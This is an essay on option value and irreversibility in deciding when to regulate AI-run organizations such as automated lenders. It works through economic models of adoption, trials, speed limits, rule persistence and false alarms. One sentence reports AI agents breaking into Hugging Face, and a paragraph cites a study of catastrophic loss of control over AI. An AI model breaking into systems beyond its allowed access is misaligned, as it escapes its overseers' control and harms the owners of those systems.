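Nobody knows whether the bank's window is closer to five years or to 15. When people are this uncertain, keeping a choice open until they know more has value, which is called option value. Opponents of early AI laws appeal to it because legislators who pass nothing this year can still pass a law next year. But the same reasoning can support early restrictions, because a government that stops banks from handing their lending to software this year can still allow it next year. Option value favors whichever choice can be reversed, and the two sides disagree about which one that is.

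### An idea from conservation

The idea comes largely from environmental economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher set it out for decisions about developing land, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a government can dam a valley now or in ten years, when people will know more about what the valley is worth. Once dammed, the valley cannot be restored. A common shortcut is to replace the uncertain future with its average and build if the average favors the dam. This leads to too much building because it ignores the government's ability to wait and act on what it learns. Arrow and Fisher called the necessary correction quasi-option value. The OECD describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

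Even with the correction, acting now is sometimes better than waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that although quasi-option value is never negative, the overall advantage of waiting can be negative. If the dam would earn enough in its first ten years, the government should build it at once, even though it can never undo the decision.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck did the same for business investment in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In their best-known example, a firm can spend 1,600 dollars on a factory that makes one widget a year forever at no further cost. A widget sells for 200 dollars now. Next year the price will change to either 300 or 100 dollars, with equal probability, and stay there. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth 600 dollars on average. Waiting a year, and then building only if the price has risen, is worth 773 dollars.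 By waiting, the firm loses a year's sales but avoids building a factory whose widgets sell for only 100 dollars.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a government has to decide whether to allow a new organizational form, such as banks that lend without human review. Allowing it is worth 10 to society in the first period. In the second period, it is worth 30 if the form turns out to be benign (probability 0.7) and −80 if harmful (probability 0.3). Everybody finds out which it is at the start of the second period.

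If the government allows the new form now and cannot undo this, the average result is

$$10 + 0.7 \times 30 - 0.3 \times 80 = 7.$$

If it holds back for one period and then allows the form only if it is benign, the average result is

$$0.7 \times 30 = 21.$$

Holding back gives up the first 10 but avoids any chance of losing 80.

An official who forgot that news was coming would wrongly allow the form now. Without news, allowing the form in the second period would be worth 21 − 24 = −3 on average, so a government that had held back would never allow it and would end up with 0. The official would compare that 0 with the 7 from allowing the form now. The news raises the value of holding back from 0 to 21, and this increase of 21 is the quasi-option value. Option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense is 21 − 7 = 14, the gain over the best the government could do if it had to decide now or never.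 On either measure, the government should hold back. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher 1997) examines how the two concepts are related.

But many changes can be undone. Suppose the new form becomes irreversible only with chance $e$, and that otherwise the government can undo it at a cost of 5 if it proves harmful. Allowing it now is then worth

$$10 + 0.7 \times 30 - 0.3\,[\,80e + 5(1-e)\,] = 29.5 - 22.5e.$$

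This is more than 21 when $e$ is below about 0.38. So if the change is probably reversible, the government should allow it and regulate later if necessary. If $e$ is 0.8, allowing it now is worth only 11.5, and the government should hold back.

In the condition for waiting, $e$ is the chance that $D + R$ is longer than $W$. If the bank's window is equally likely to be any length between five and 15 years, outsiders who need six years to notice and respond have an $e$ of 0.1, and outsiders who need ten years have an $e$ of 0.5. With these payoffs, the decision changes at a little under nine years. A government that could shorten its response from ten years to six would have good reason to let the banks go ahead, but it would have to be fairly sure it could respond that fast.

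The threshold also depends heavily on the other numbers. If the harm were 200 instead of 80, the threshold would fall from 0.38 to about 0.15. If the first-period gain were 2 instead of 10, the threshold would fall to about 0.02, because the government would give up little by holding back.

### When the restriction is what sticks

In the example so far, the government could easily lift its restriction as soon as the news was good, but real restrictions gain defenders. Banks that have kept their loan officers may want to keep out rivals that have none, and the office that enforces the restriction may want to keep its staff. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance that nobody ever lifts it. Holding back is then worth only 10.5, and allowing the new form now is better unless $e$ is above about 0.84.

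More generally, if the restriction has a chance $r$ of never being lifted, holding back is worth $21(1-r)$, and allowing the form now is better when

$$e < \frac{8.5 + 21r}{22.5}.$$

Once $r$ is above two-thirds, the government should allow the form even if it is certain that it could never reverse that decision. The 0.5, like the other numbers, is invented, and how often early rules persist is a question of fact.

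The OECD notes that in pollution policy, both the benefits of protection and the costs of the policy can be irreversible. If a government fails to act and a species dies out, no later government can bring it back. But if the government makes power companies install expensive equipment and the pollution turns out to be harmless, nobody can recover the money. Organizations face similar risks: a bank may lose the people who could take over lending from AI again, or a rule may remain after the reason for it is gone. Someone who counts only one of these risks will usually conclude that option value supports their position.

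### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

The example also assumes that the news arrives whether or not anyone uses the new form. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, as opposed to dependent learning, where the information comes only from going ahead. An oil company usually has to drill to find out whether there is oil under the sea. But biologists don't have to clear a forest to find out whether its plants contain useful medicines, and would learn more by studying them where they grow. Recent work on AI makes the same distinction between learning by waiting and learning by doing.

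AI developers often say they have to learn by doing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an interviewer in 2025 that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks was to "ship product and learn". He has a commercial interest in this view, but it may still be right about many risks. For example, a laboratory can test whether lending software discriminates between two invented applicants, but can't easily test whether loan officers will still check the software's work after three years without a problem.

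If the government can learn about the new form only from its use, it learns nothing by holding back. In the example, holding back is then worth 0, because the government faces the same unattractive gamble in the second period as before. Allowing the new form now is worth at least 7 for any value of $e$, so it is always the better choice.

But the government could allow it for only some banks. Suppose that a trial in a tenth of them would produce the same news. It would be worth

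$$21 + 0.1\,(8.5 - 22.5e) = 21.85 - 2.25e,$$

which beats allowing the form everywhere when $e$ is above about 0.38. The trial gives the government almost everything it hoped to get from holding back, including in the case where holding back teaches it nothing.

This depends on how much use is needed to reveal the harm, which Fisher and Hanemann also saw as crucial. Suppose that a trial in a tenth of the banks had a one in ten chance of exposing a harmful form. If the trial found nothing, the government's estimate of the chance of harm would fall only from 30 percent to about 28 percent. Allowing the form in the other banks would still lose 0.6 on average, so the government would not have learned enough to expand the trial.

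### A slow start under learning by waiting

Several economists have built models of how fast society should adopt AI, and their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that people learn only by waiting. Their model economy has many industries, each of which can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may one day cause a disaster, which would damage every industry using it and leave some unable to switch back. People do not know in advance whether a disaster will happen, but they become more confident that it won't with every year that passes without one.

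An industry should switch when

$$\text{gain this year} > \mu\lambda\eta \times \text{loss from being stuck}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the current estimate of the chance that the technology is of the disastrous kind, $\lambda$ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is of that kind, and $\eta$ is the chance that an industry cannot switch back. $\eta$ corresponds to $e$ in the worked example.

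In their numerical illustration, $\mu$ starts at 20 percent, $\lambda$ is 5 percent a year and $\eta$ is a half. The chance that a disaster traps a given industry in the first year is therefore only about 0.5 percent. But the damage is between one and five times what the industry produces, and it is permanent. After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology's output grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one's, the new technology should reach every industry in about 40 years. If the difference is 1.8 points, it should take almost 60.

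Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a more promising technology should take longer to spread. They assume that a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth also means faster-growing damage. And when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of them. In their model, the more promising technology can still start sooner. With their numbers, the first industry switches after about nine years if the technology grows quickly and after about 18 years if it grows slowly.

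These decades partly reflect how the illustration is set up and are not a forecast. The new technology starts out no better than the old one, so industries give up almost nothing by waiting in the first few years. If AI already saved a bank a fifth of its costs, the best delay would be shorter. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that nobody knows the values of these parameters with any confidence, and that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse.

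Without regulation, firms in this model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order if the industries that could harm others most would suffer least themselves. A tax designed for each industry would correct this, but the government would need to know a great deal about each one. A simpler policy is to let low-risk industries choose freely and make high-risk ones wait until a set date.

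### Learning by doing favors an earlier start

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replied that this case for delay depends on people learning about harm while they wait. In his two-period model, people discover harm by using AI, and their chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI.

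Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that harmful AI also does damage of 3, and that later periods count as much as earlier ones. A government that could not learn would adopt AI only if it thought the chance of harm was below a third. If it can learn by doing and can undo adoption, it should adopt fully even at a 40 percent chance of harm. It expects to lose 0.2 in the first period, but it has a 60 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second, and it can stop if AI proves harmful.

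If a government cannot undo adoption, the effect of being able to learn depends on how optimistic it was initially. A government that sees a 30 percent chance of harm would adopt AI everywhere if it could not learn. Since it can, it should start with about 58 percent of the economy and wait for news before adopting the rest. A government that sees a 36 percent chance of harm would adopt nothing if it could not learn, but with learning it should start with about 44 percent, because it may learn enough to expand. The table gives Gans' general results for how the ability to learn changes the best level of adoption in the first period.

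| | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Higher | Lower for optimists, higher or unchanged for pessimists |
| Learning by waiting | Unchanged | Lower for optimists, unchanged for pessimists |

In Gans' model, learning is always a reason to adopt more in only one case, when people learn by doing and can undo what they did. Learning by waiting is never a reason to adopt more. So someone who wants to use the model against early restrictions on AI organizations has to show both that outsiders would learn from the use of these organizations and that outsiders could still reverse that use.

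*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives a second reason for caution about early restrictions. It considers two competing technologies whose harms people discover mainly by adopting them. A government that prohibits one may never learn whether it was harmful, and knows little about the alternative. Gans concludes that liability for actual harm often works better than prohibition in advance, because developers who expect to pay will consider both known and possible harms. This supports Hanson's preference for liability, at least where courts can enforce it.

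### Trials and speed limits

A government can allow a developer to release a system to a limited number of users before deciding whether to prohibit it or allow it everywhere. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model this kind of trial in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, the chance of learning something useful rises with the number of testers until it reaches certainty, with the first testers adding the most. For example, if 10,000 testers are enough to be certain, 2,500 might give an even chance. But certainty could also require the whole population, in which case no limited trial would be conclusive.

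A tax on harm does not work in this model because developers are more optimistic than everybody else and the government cannot see how optimistic each one is. Suppose society sees a 10 percent chance that a system will do damage of 100, so it expects to lose 10. A developer who sees a 1 percent chance expects to pay only 1 in tax, so the government would have to charge ten times the damage to make this developer as careful as society wants. For a developer who sees a 5 percent chance, it would have to charge only twice the damage. Liability would have the same weakness if owners believed they would never have to pay.

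Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that a regulator decide in two stages. It first either allows a system's release or requires a limited trial. After a trial, it either allows wide release or requires the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, this achieves the best possible result for society without the regulator having to know what developers believe. They mention that more than 50 financial regulators have adopted similar trials, starting with Britain's in 2015. They also cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026, meant to produce information about the system's risks, as evidence that developers will sometimes run such trials voluntarily.

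A trial works best for harms that appear early and among few users. In the model, early results can differ from long-run ones, and some uncertainty remains after the trial. For organizations, the long-run results are the main concern. A one-year trial of automated lending would show how many loans went bad that year, but it would give little evidence of whether the bank could still lend without the software ten years later.

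*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by doing. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm knows or wants.

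They prove that the regulator can best protect itself with an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may go in each period that the regulator adjusts as news comes in. For example, a regulator might let software make the final decision on 10 percent of a bank's loans in the first year. In the second year, it might raise the cap to 30 percent if nothing has gone wrong, or allow no more than 10 percent if something has gone wrong. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

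In the proof, if a firm is keener on the technology than society is, it will normally go as fast as the cap allows. If it goes slower, it has probably learned something that makes it worth keeping its options open, and society benefits from this caution even more than the firm does. So the regulator only has to stop the firm from going too fast. It can leave the firm free to go slower without finding out what the firm knows.

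Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee which the regulator would still want to follow later. This matters because firms may not take a policy seriously if they expect the regulator to abandon it.

"Best" here means best in the worst case, so another policy might do better on average. The theorem doesn't imply that the limit should be low. If the regulator's own information supported rapid adoption, the limit would be high and might never slow anyone down. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on the largest AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from developing them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. They leave open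 where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

They also mention that going slowly gives people time to reduce the harm as well as to learn about it. A government could use the time to write laws or train inspectors, for example. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much this benefit depends on what people do with the time. The paper is about a catastrophic loss of control over AI, a much larger danger than organizational risk, and its numbers rest on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its main scenario, a leading developer has to make its final system about 57 times less dangerous to stay under a monthly limit on risk. This would take at least 17 months of safety research, even if the developer used all its computing power for it. The developer also has to finish the system within 30 months, or a rival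 could overtake it. If safety research were half as productive, it would take over 34 months, and no policy could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

The same is true of organizations on a smaller scale. If a government holds back automated lending for three years and nobody studies it or trains inspectors in that time, borrowers lose three years of cheaper loans and the government faces the same decision as before.

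### Rinehart's case for not passing AI bills

In *The Value of Waiting* (February 2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute uses option value to argue against new AI laws. He argues that the widening gap between technology and the law, a common complaint, is often a reason to wait, because legislators who act early may regulate the wrong thing. He says that regulators hold a "regulatory real option", meaning that they can act now or keep their authority for later, when they know more. A new rule uses up this option, so its benefits should exceed its immediate costs by enough to make up for the lost flexibility.

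He adds that AI is still governed while lawmakers wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI. Courts can apply discrimination law to algorithms, and agencies can protect consumers and recall products. He accepts that waiting makes it harder for companies to plan, because they don't know what rules they will face. This is why some large technology firms ask for federal legislation. But he thinks hurried state laws could leave everyone worse off than the uncertainty does.

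To support his argument, Rinehart quotes the economists Bronwyn Hall and Beethika Khan, who observed that the choice at any moment is between adopting now and deferring the decision. Hall and Khan were writing about the adoption of new technology. By their reasoning, a bank can automate its lending now or decide later, and it may lose that choice by automating now. So the opposite of Rinehart's reading is at least as close to the original: society has an option while its organizations have not yet changed, and it uses up this option by letting them change.

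Each reading leaves out the irreversibility that the other depends on. Rinehart counts the flexibility that legislators lose by passing a law, but not what they may lose if banks and AI developers reorganize while they wait. In the worked example, he treats $e$ as close to zero. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, industries may be unable to give up the new technology, but the government can always lift a restriction once it has served its purpose, so $r$ is zero. The restrictions in the models of Guerreiro and colleagues and of Koh and Sanguanmoo are also reversible.

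These omissions can change the answer. The table shows the value of each choice in the worked example when one or both irreversibilities are large.

| | Allow now | Hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Only the restriction may stick ($e = 0$, $r = 0.5$) | 29.5 | 10.5 |
| Only the new form may stick ($e = 0.8$, $r = 0$) | 11.5 | 21 |
| Both may stick ($e = 0.8$, $r = 0.5$) | 11.5 | 10.5 |

The choice Rinehart favors is worth much more than the alternative in the first row and much less in the second. In the third, the two choices are worth almost the same, so a small change in any payoff could reverse the result.

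An option is worth little to someone who cannot use it, so his argument is stronger for banks, whose supervisors already have the necessary powers, than for AI developers. Legislators could pass a law about developers later, but that would probably take years, and $e$ grows in the meantime.

Bills also differ in how they affect later choices. A law that forbids a type of organization narrows what people can choose later, while one that makes companies report how they use AI mostly gives legislators more information for later decisions. Winter and Bullock use option value to argue for measures of this kind. Rinehart says that for the gravest risks, detection matters more than prevention. But companies hold most of the evidence about their internal systems, so better detection may require one of the bills he would rather not see passed.

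### From technologies to organizations

All these models are about adopting a technology that may do damage, not about whether outsiders can still restrain the organizations that adopt it. Applying them to organizational risk is therefore an extension, and parts of it are rather shaky.

The models assume that people recognize harm when it happens. This is why a quiet year counts as evidence of safety in Acemoglu and Lensman's model. But an organization that outsiders no longer control may look ordinary for years. Suppose again that a new form has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. If outsiders would notice the harm within a year nine times out of ten, a quiet year cuts that chance to about 4 percent. If they would notice it only one time in five, a quiet year cuts it only to about 26 percent. Rules that shorten $D$ therefore make waiting more informative, both for a government that has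 allowed the new form and needs to catch problems and for one that is running a trial and needs to know when it can safely expand it.

The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model can also see how far the firm has scaled up its technology. A government can count data centers or a product's users much more easily than it can measure how many decisions a bank's staff still make for themselves, especially when the staff formally approve every one. A bank could easily evade a speed limit on the share of loans that software decides if its loan officers could comply by clicking "approve" without reading.

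Another difference is that regulators in the models stay equally powerful however far adoption goes, while organizational risk is partly the risk that regulators will lose power. If automation gives banks and developers more influence over the government, $e$ rises as more organizations change, so the government can't look up a fixed value before it decides. Allowing the first ten banks to automate may therefore be much safer than allowing the next hundred.

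This is an argument for small trials, which also give outsiders a chance to learn by doing. A town council that waits keeps its own choice open and can learn from the towns that went first, which bear the risk. But if every town waits, none of them learns anything. And a trial in a tenth of the banks keeps the choice open only if, when the trial ends, the other nine-tenths still have loan officers who can judge a loan.

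## What acting too early costs

In the worked example, an early restriction could do damage in only two ways. Society would lose the benefits of the new form for a while, and it might never lift the restriction. Real laws have also missed their target, driven away useful suppliers, protected large firms from small ones and given governments powers that officials misused. Examples of each are easy to find, but it is much harder to find out how often they happen.

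### A law about tape recorders

In the late 1980s American record companies feared digital audio tape, which would let people copy music at home with no loss of quality. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Berkman Klein Center's *Royalties Established Under “Audio Home Recording Act” of 1992* reproduces the text, which requires anyone who makes or imports digital audio recorders, or blank media for them, to file a notice and pay royalties. It also requires recorders to contain a system that blocks copies of copies. In exchange, record companies gave up the right to sue people for copying music privately.

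Few consumers bought the tape machines. By the late 1990s people were copying music with computers and swapping it over the internet. This took the record companies by surprise, according to Gonzalez in *Recording Industry Association of America, Inc. v. Diamond Multimedia Systems, Inc*. They sued the maker of the Rio, an early portable MP3 player, and lost in 1999 because the Rio copied its music from computers, and the Act's definition of a recorder left out general-purpose computers. In 2020 another court refused to extend the Act to newer products. *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act*, a DisCo article from a technology trade association, claims the broader reading would have covered laptops and smartphones.

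Legislators had to define a recorder, and they described the kind they were worried about in 1992. The mistake did fairly little harm, since few people made the machines that owed royalties. But the record companies had spent years lobbying for a law that was almost no use against file sharing.

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, professors at Oxford and Munich, give an older example in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026). They say that the authorities first worried that passengers on steam trains would suffocate at over 20 miles an hour, and neglected boilers that could explode. (The suffocation story may be partly legend.)

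Legislators regulating AI have had similar trouble. In *A Moving Target*, a 2025 essay on AI policy, Leicht points out that the rules European legislators added to the AI Act for general-purpose models depended partly on how much computing went into training a model. Developers then began getting better results by letting models compute for longer when answering, which training figures do not capture. He thinks SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have had the same problem.

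A law about AI organizations could easily miss firms it should cover. Suppose it applied to firms with more than 1,000 AI agents. A firm could avoid the law by dividing the same work among 900 agents, because there is no settled definition of what counts as one agent. The law would also miss a bank with a single lending model that nobody checks.

### How long rules and agencies last

There is less evidence than one might expect for the claim, often made, that regulation is almost never repealed. Winter and Bullock write that regulatory regimes are harder to change than people expect, and Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser write that rules are more likely to persist than to be revisited, but neither pair gives a count. In 2017 the consulting firm Deloitte estimated that about two-thirds of American federal regulations had never been updated, but some of those may have gone unchanged because they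 still work.

Political scientists have better figures for agencies. In 1976 Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 federal organizations he studied from 1923, or 85 percent, still existed 50 years later. David Lewis found in 2002 that 62 percent of the agencies created after 1946 had disappeared by 1997. They chose their agencies and defined an ending differently, so a new AI agency's chance of survival could be almost anywhere between 38 and 85 percent. The invented value of 0.5 for $r$, the chance that nobody lifts a restriction, is not obviously too high or too low.

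It is clearer why rules persist than how often they do. An American agency usually has to repeal a rule through the same procedure it used to adopt it. Dickinson (2026) adds in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies tend to avoid this slow procedure and let their rules go out of date. Supporters also defend a rule they fought for. When the European Commission announced that it would revise the AI Act, civil society groups warned against undermining protections they had worked hard to win, most of which had not yet taken effect.

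Network Law Review's *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* argues that EU digital laws stay as they were when legislators passed them, despite their review clauses. The EU did postpone its high-risk rules within eight months, but this is only a partial counterexample, since the postponement mostly changed dates. It also came before companies had paid to comply, and a company that has paid has a reason to want its rivals to pay too.

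### What happened to medical implants

Gans warns that legal uncertainty can discourage innovation, and cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a "potential legal extension" of product liability. The study, *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019), describes lawsuits, not an extension of liability by any legislature. Jaw implants made by Vitek had caused widespread problems. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Makers of silicone breast implants and their suppliers faced similar lawsuits. Suppliers then began to stop selling materials for implants of all kinds.

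Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices between 1985 and 1995, leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. This suggests that the loss of supplies caused the decline, rather than patients losing faith in implants. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost at least 4.1 billion dollars a year, without subtracting the value of any injuries avoided.

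The suppliers left because the legal risk outweighed their profit from implants. Suppose a supplier makes 1 billion dollars a year in profit, 1 million of it from implants, and sees a 2 percent chance each year of an implant lawsuit costing 100 million. Its expected loss from lawsuits is 2 million dollars a year, twice what it earns from implants, so it stops selling without taking the benefit to patients into account.

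Congress exempted such suppliers in 1998, but implant patenting recovered only gradually, four to five years later.

This case is awkward for people who prefer liability to new rules, including Hanson, because the chill came from ordinary lawsuits under general law. But it isn't typical of liability. Galasso and Luo cite two earlier large studies, one of them their own, in which more liability was associated with more research or patenting on average, partly because companies invested in safer products. Their later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits reduced the number of new devices of the kind concerned but did not slow firms' patenting, and seemed to lead firms to develop safer devices.

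They think the chill is most likely where harm is hard to predict and many of the supplier's customers are small firms that would go bankrupt before paying. They mention AI as a possible example. A developer that feared paying for its customers' mistakes might stop selling its system to clinics and welfare offices. It could still use the system itself, and outsiders would then have less access to it than before.

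### Rules that only large firms can afford

Many costs of complying with a rule are about the same for every firm. If lawyers and audits cost $2 million a year, that is 20 percent of sales for a firm with $10 million in sales, but 0.02 percent for a firm with $10 billion.

Dickinson cites a Mississippi law that makes social media platforms verify their users' ages. Bluesky, a small competitor of the major platforms, stopped operating there in 2025, and Mastodon, also small, said it did not have the means to comply. Europe's data protection law had a similar effect on the companies that supply websites with advertising and analytics. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15 percent fewer of these suppliers in the week after the law took effect in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than Google, and concentration in that market rose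 by 17 percent.

Large firms can also influence the wording of a rule. Dickinson draws on the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The Audio Home Recording Act fits Stigler's argument because it gave record companies a royalty.

This harm could defeat the purpose of a rule meant to reduce organizational risk. If only two developers could meet a licensing regime's requirements, customers would have almost no alternatives, and the regime would limit competition for the two organizations that outsiders have most reason to watch.

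But the effect is probably small for the largest developers, because a firm that cannot afford an audit cannot afford to train a leading model. Legislators can also exempt small firms, and the audits in Illinois apply only to large developers. Ordinary firms that use AI may suffer more. For instance, a rule on automated lending could hurt a small credit union much more than a national bank and leave borrowers with fewer lenders.

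### The watcher as the next problem

A government that can restrain powerful organizations is itself a powerful organization, and the people who run it are insiders. Dickinson lists biased enforcement among the hidden drawbacks of early legislation. An official who licenses AI systems could, for example, delay the license of a company that had criticized the president.

The history of the FBI shows how an agency that is supposed to watch dangerous organizations can itself escape outside control. In 1936 President Franklin Roosevelt asked the bureau to gather intelligence on fascists and communists in the United States. By the 1960s it was running secret operations against civil rights leaders. Its agents bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms and sent him an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. Most outsiders learned of these operations only after burglars stole files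 from a small FBI office in 1971, and a Senate committee published a full account in 1976. The detection delay was well over a decade.

A government could use a switch like Benedict's "kill switch" for autonomous trading organizations to shut down a newspaper or an opposition party that ran on AI. Even mild measures carry some risk of misuse. If developers report to an agency in confidence, the agency learns what the best systems can do before the legislature, the courts or the public do. This would help a head of state who wanted to misuse such a system.

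The fear that officials will abuse power over AI is a good reason to divide that power and let courts and legislators see how officials use it. It is a weaker reason to give the state no power at all, because the managers of AI developers already control these systems. If no government can restrain those managers, they have the power that people feared officials would abuse, and voters cannot remove them.

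### Warnings that nobody believes

According to AI Impacts' summary, Hanson thinks that if many people publicly worry about AI before the problem is acute, the public will learn to treat such worries as scaremongering and take them less seriously when they are right.

The mechanism is ordinary learning from experience. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a group of experts is careful, with one warning in five false, or alarmist, with four in five false. At first, this person gives each warning a 50 percent chance of being right. After two false alarms, the chance that the experts are the careful kind has fallen to

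$$\frac{0.2^2}{0.2^2+0.8^2} \approx 0.06,$$

and this person gives the next warning only about a 24 percent chance of being right.

Hanson offered no evidence that this happens with AI, and most of the research on false alarms concerns the weather. About three in four American tornado warnings are false. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed more people where false alarms had been more common. A one-standard-deviation rise in the share of false alarms increased expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. But when Jungkyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States in 2019, they found that the share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents took shelter. People also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

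Experience with AI is no clearer. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and many researchers called this hype. OpenAI released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. European legislators still added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act in 2023. The company may have lost some credibility through the false alarm, but this evidently didn't stop governments from listening.

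The damage should also depend on what people predict. If someone says that AI will run most banks by a certain year and it doesn't, they may discredit others who worry about different dangers. Asking for incident reports because nobody knows what is happening carries less of this risk, since it involves no prediction and finding few incidents would still be useful.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

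The most systematic evidence on mistaken precaution comes from *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's report *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The agency's first volume of that name, from 2001, covered only dangers that governments ignored for too long. Its editors asked industry for examples of the opposite mistake but received none they considered suitable.

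Hansen and Tickner searched the literature on health and the environment and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false positive only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. The numbers below come from their list.

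| Their verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False positive | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false positives were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to approve food irradiation, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. Hansen and Tickner conclude that genuine false positives are rare and that fear of them should not prevent justified precaution.

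The swine flu case shows the harm a false alarm can do. After one soldier died of a new strain in early 1976, President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine, which raised the risk of a rare nerve disease, and the government stopped the program in December. It had spent over 100 million dollars, and legal claims probably cost it about as much again. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. By some accounts, the head of the disease control agency rejected this because distributing the vaccine would take too long, which means he thought $R$ was longer than the time they would have.

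The review refutes the idea that critics had a long list of proven mistakes, but it does not show that only 4 in 88 precautionary rules are mistaken. Without the 11 cases where regulators never acted, the share of mistakes is 4 in 77, or about 5 percent. If regulators acted on all 32 undecided risks and every one turned out to be harmless, the share would be about 47 percent. This range is wide because it is hard to prove that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner note that the international cancer agency had classified only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. They also accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently.

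Counting cases also leaves out how much harm each mistake did. Winter and Bullock suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear power has probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution, by keeping dirtier power plants in use. Hansen and Tickner, however, blame the decline of American nuclear power mainly on its cost. If Winter and Bullock are even partly right, this one case did more harm than all four confirmed false positives together.

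They also claim that people can catch over-regulation quickly. The swine flu program ended within a year, but saccharin kept its warning label from 1977 until 2000. The US Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated bacon in 1968 and approved no new uses of irradiation until 1983.

Other differences also make these figures a poor guide to organizations. Most of the suspected hazards were substances, and regulating a substance doesn't change its effect on a rat, whereas organizations change their behavior in response to rules. Scientists usually had some experimental evidence before regulators acted, but warnings about AI organizations still rest largely on argument and simulation. No scientific panel could establish with high confidence that a ministry had never been at risk of escaping outside control, so almost every early rule on organizations would be among the undecided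 cases.

### Whether AI is ready for comprehensive rules

Leicht wrote his essay just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws. He was glad the ban had failed, because governments might need to act at any time, but he did not think anyone knew enough to write comprehensive rules. Nobody could tell which technical approach would last. Chip purchases do not reveal the answer, since the same chips suit many approaches, and by the time the answer shows up in jobs and growth, it may be too late to respond. He still supported transparency rules and more government capacity.

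His argument applies best to rules about the technology. A rule that makes a bank's directors responsible for its loans doesn't depend on how the lending model was trained. Leicht responds to such proposals by arguing that even liability fits ordinary products better than AI agents, because responsibility is hard to divide among an agent, its owner and its developer.

Dickinson goes further and argues that general law is nearly always enough, since fraud is illegal whatever tool people use. But a victim has to know whom to sue. Hadfield (2026), a professor at Johns Hopkins University, argues that law also needs infrastructure, such as registers that identify autonomous agents. General law would work better with such a register, although legislators would have to pass a new statute to create it.

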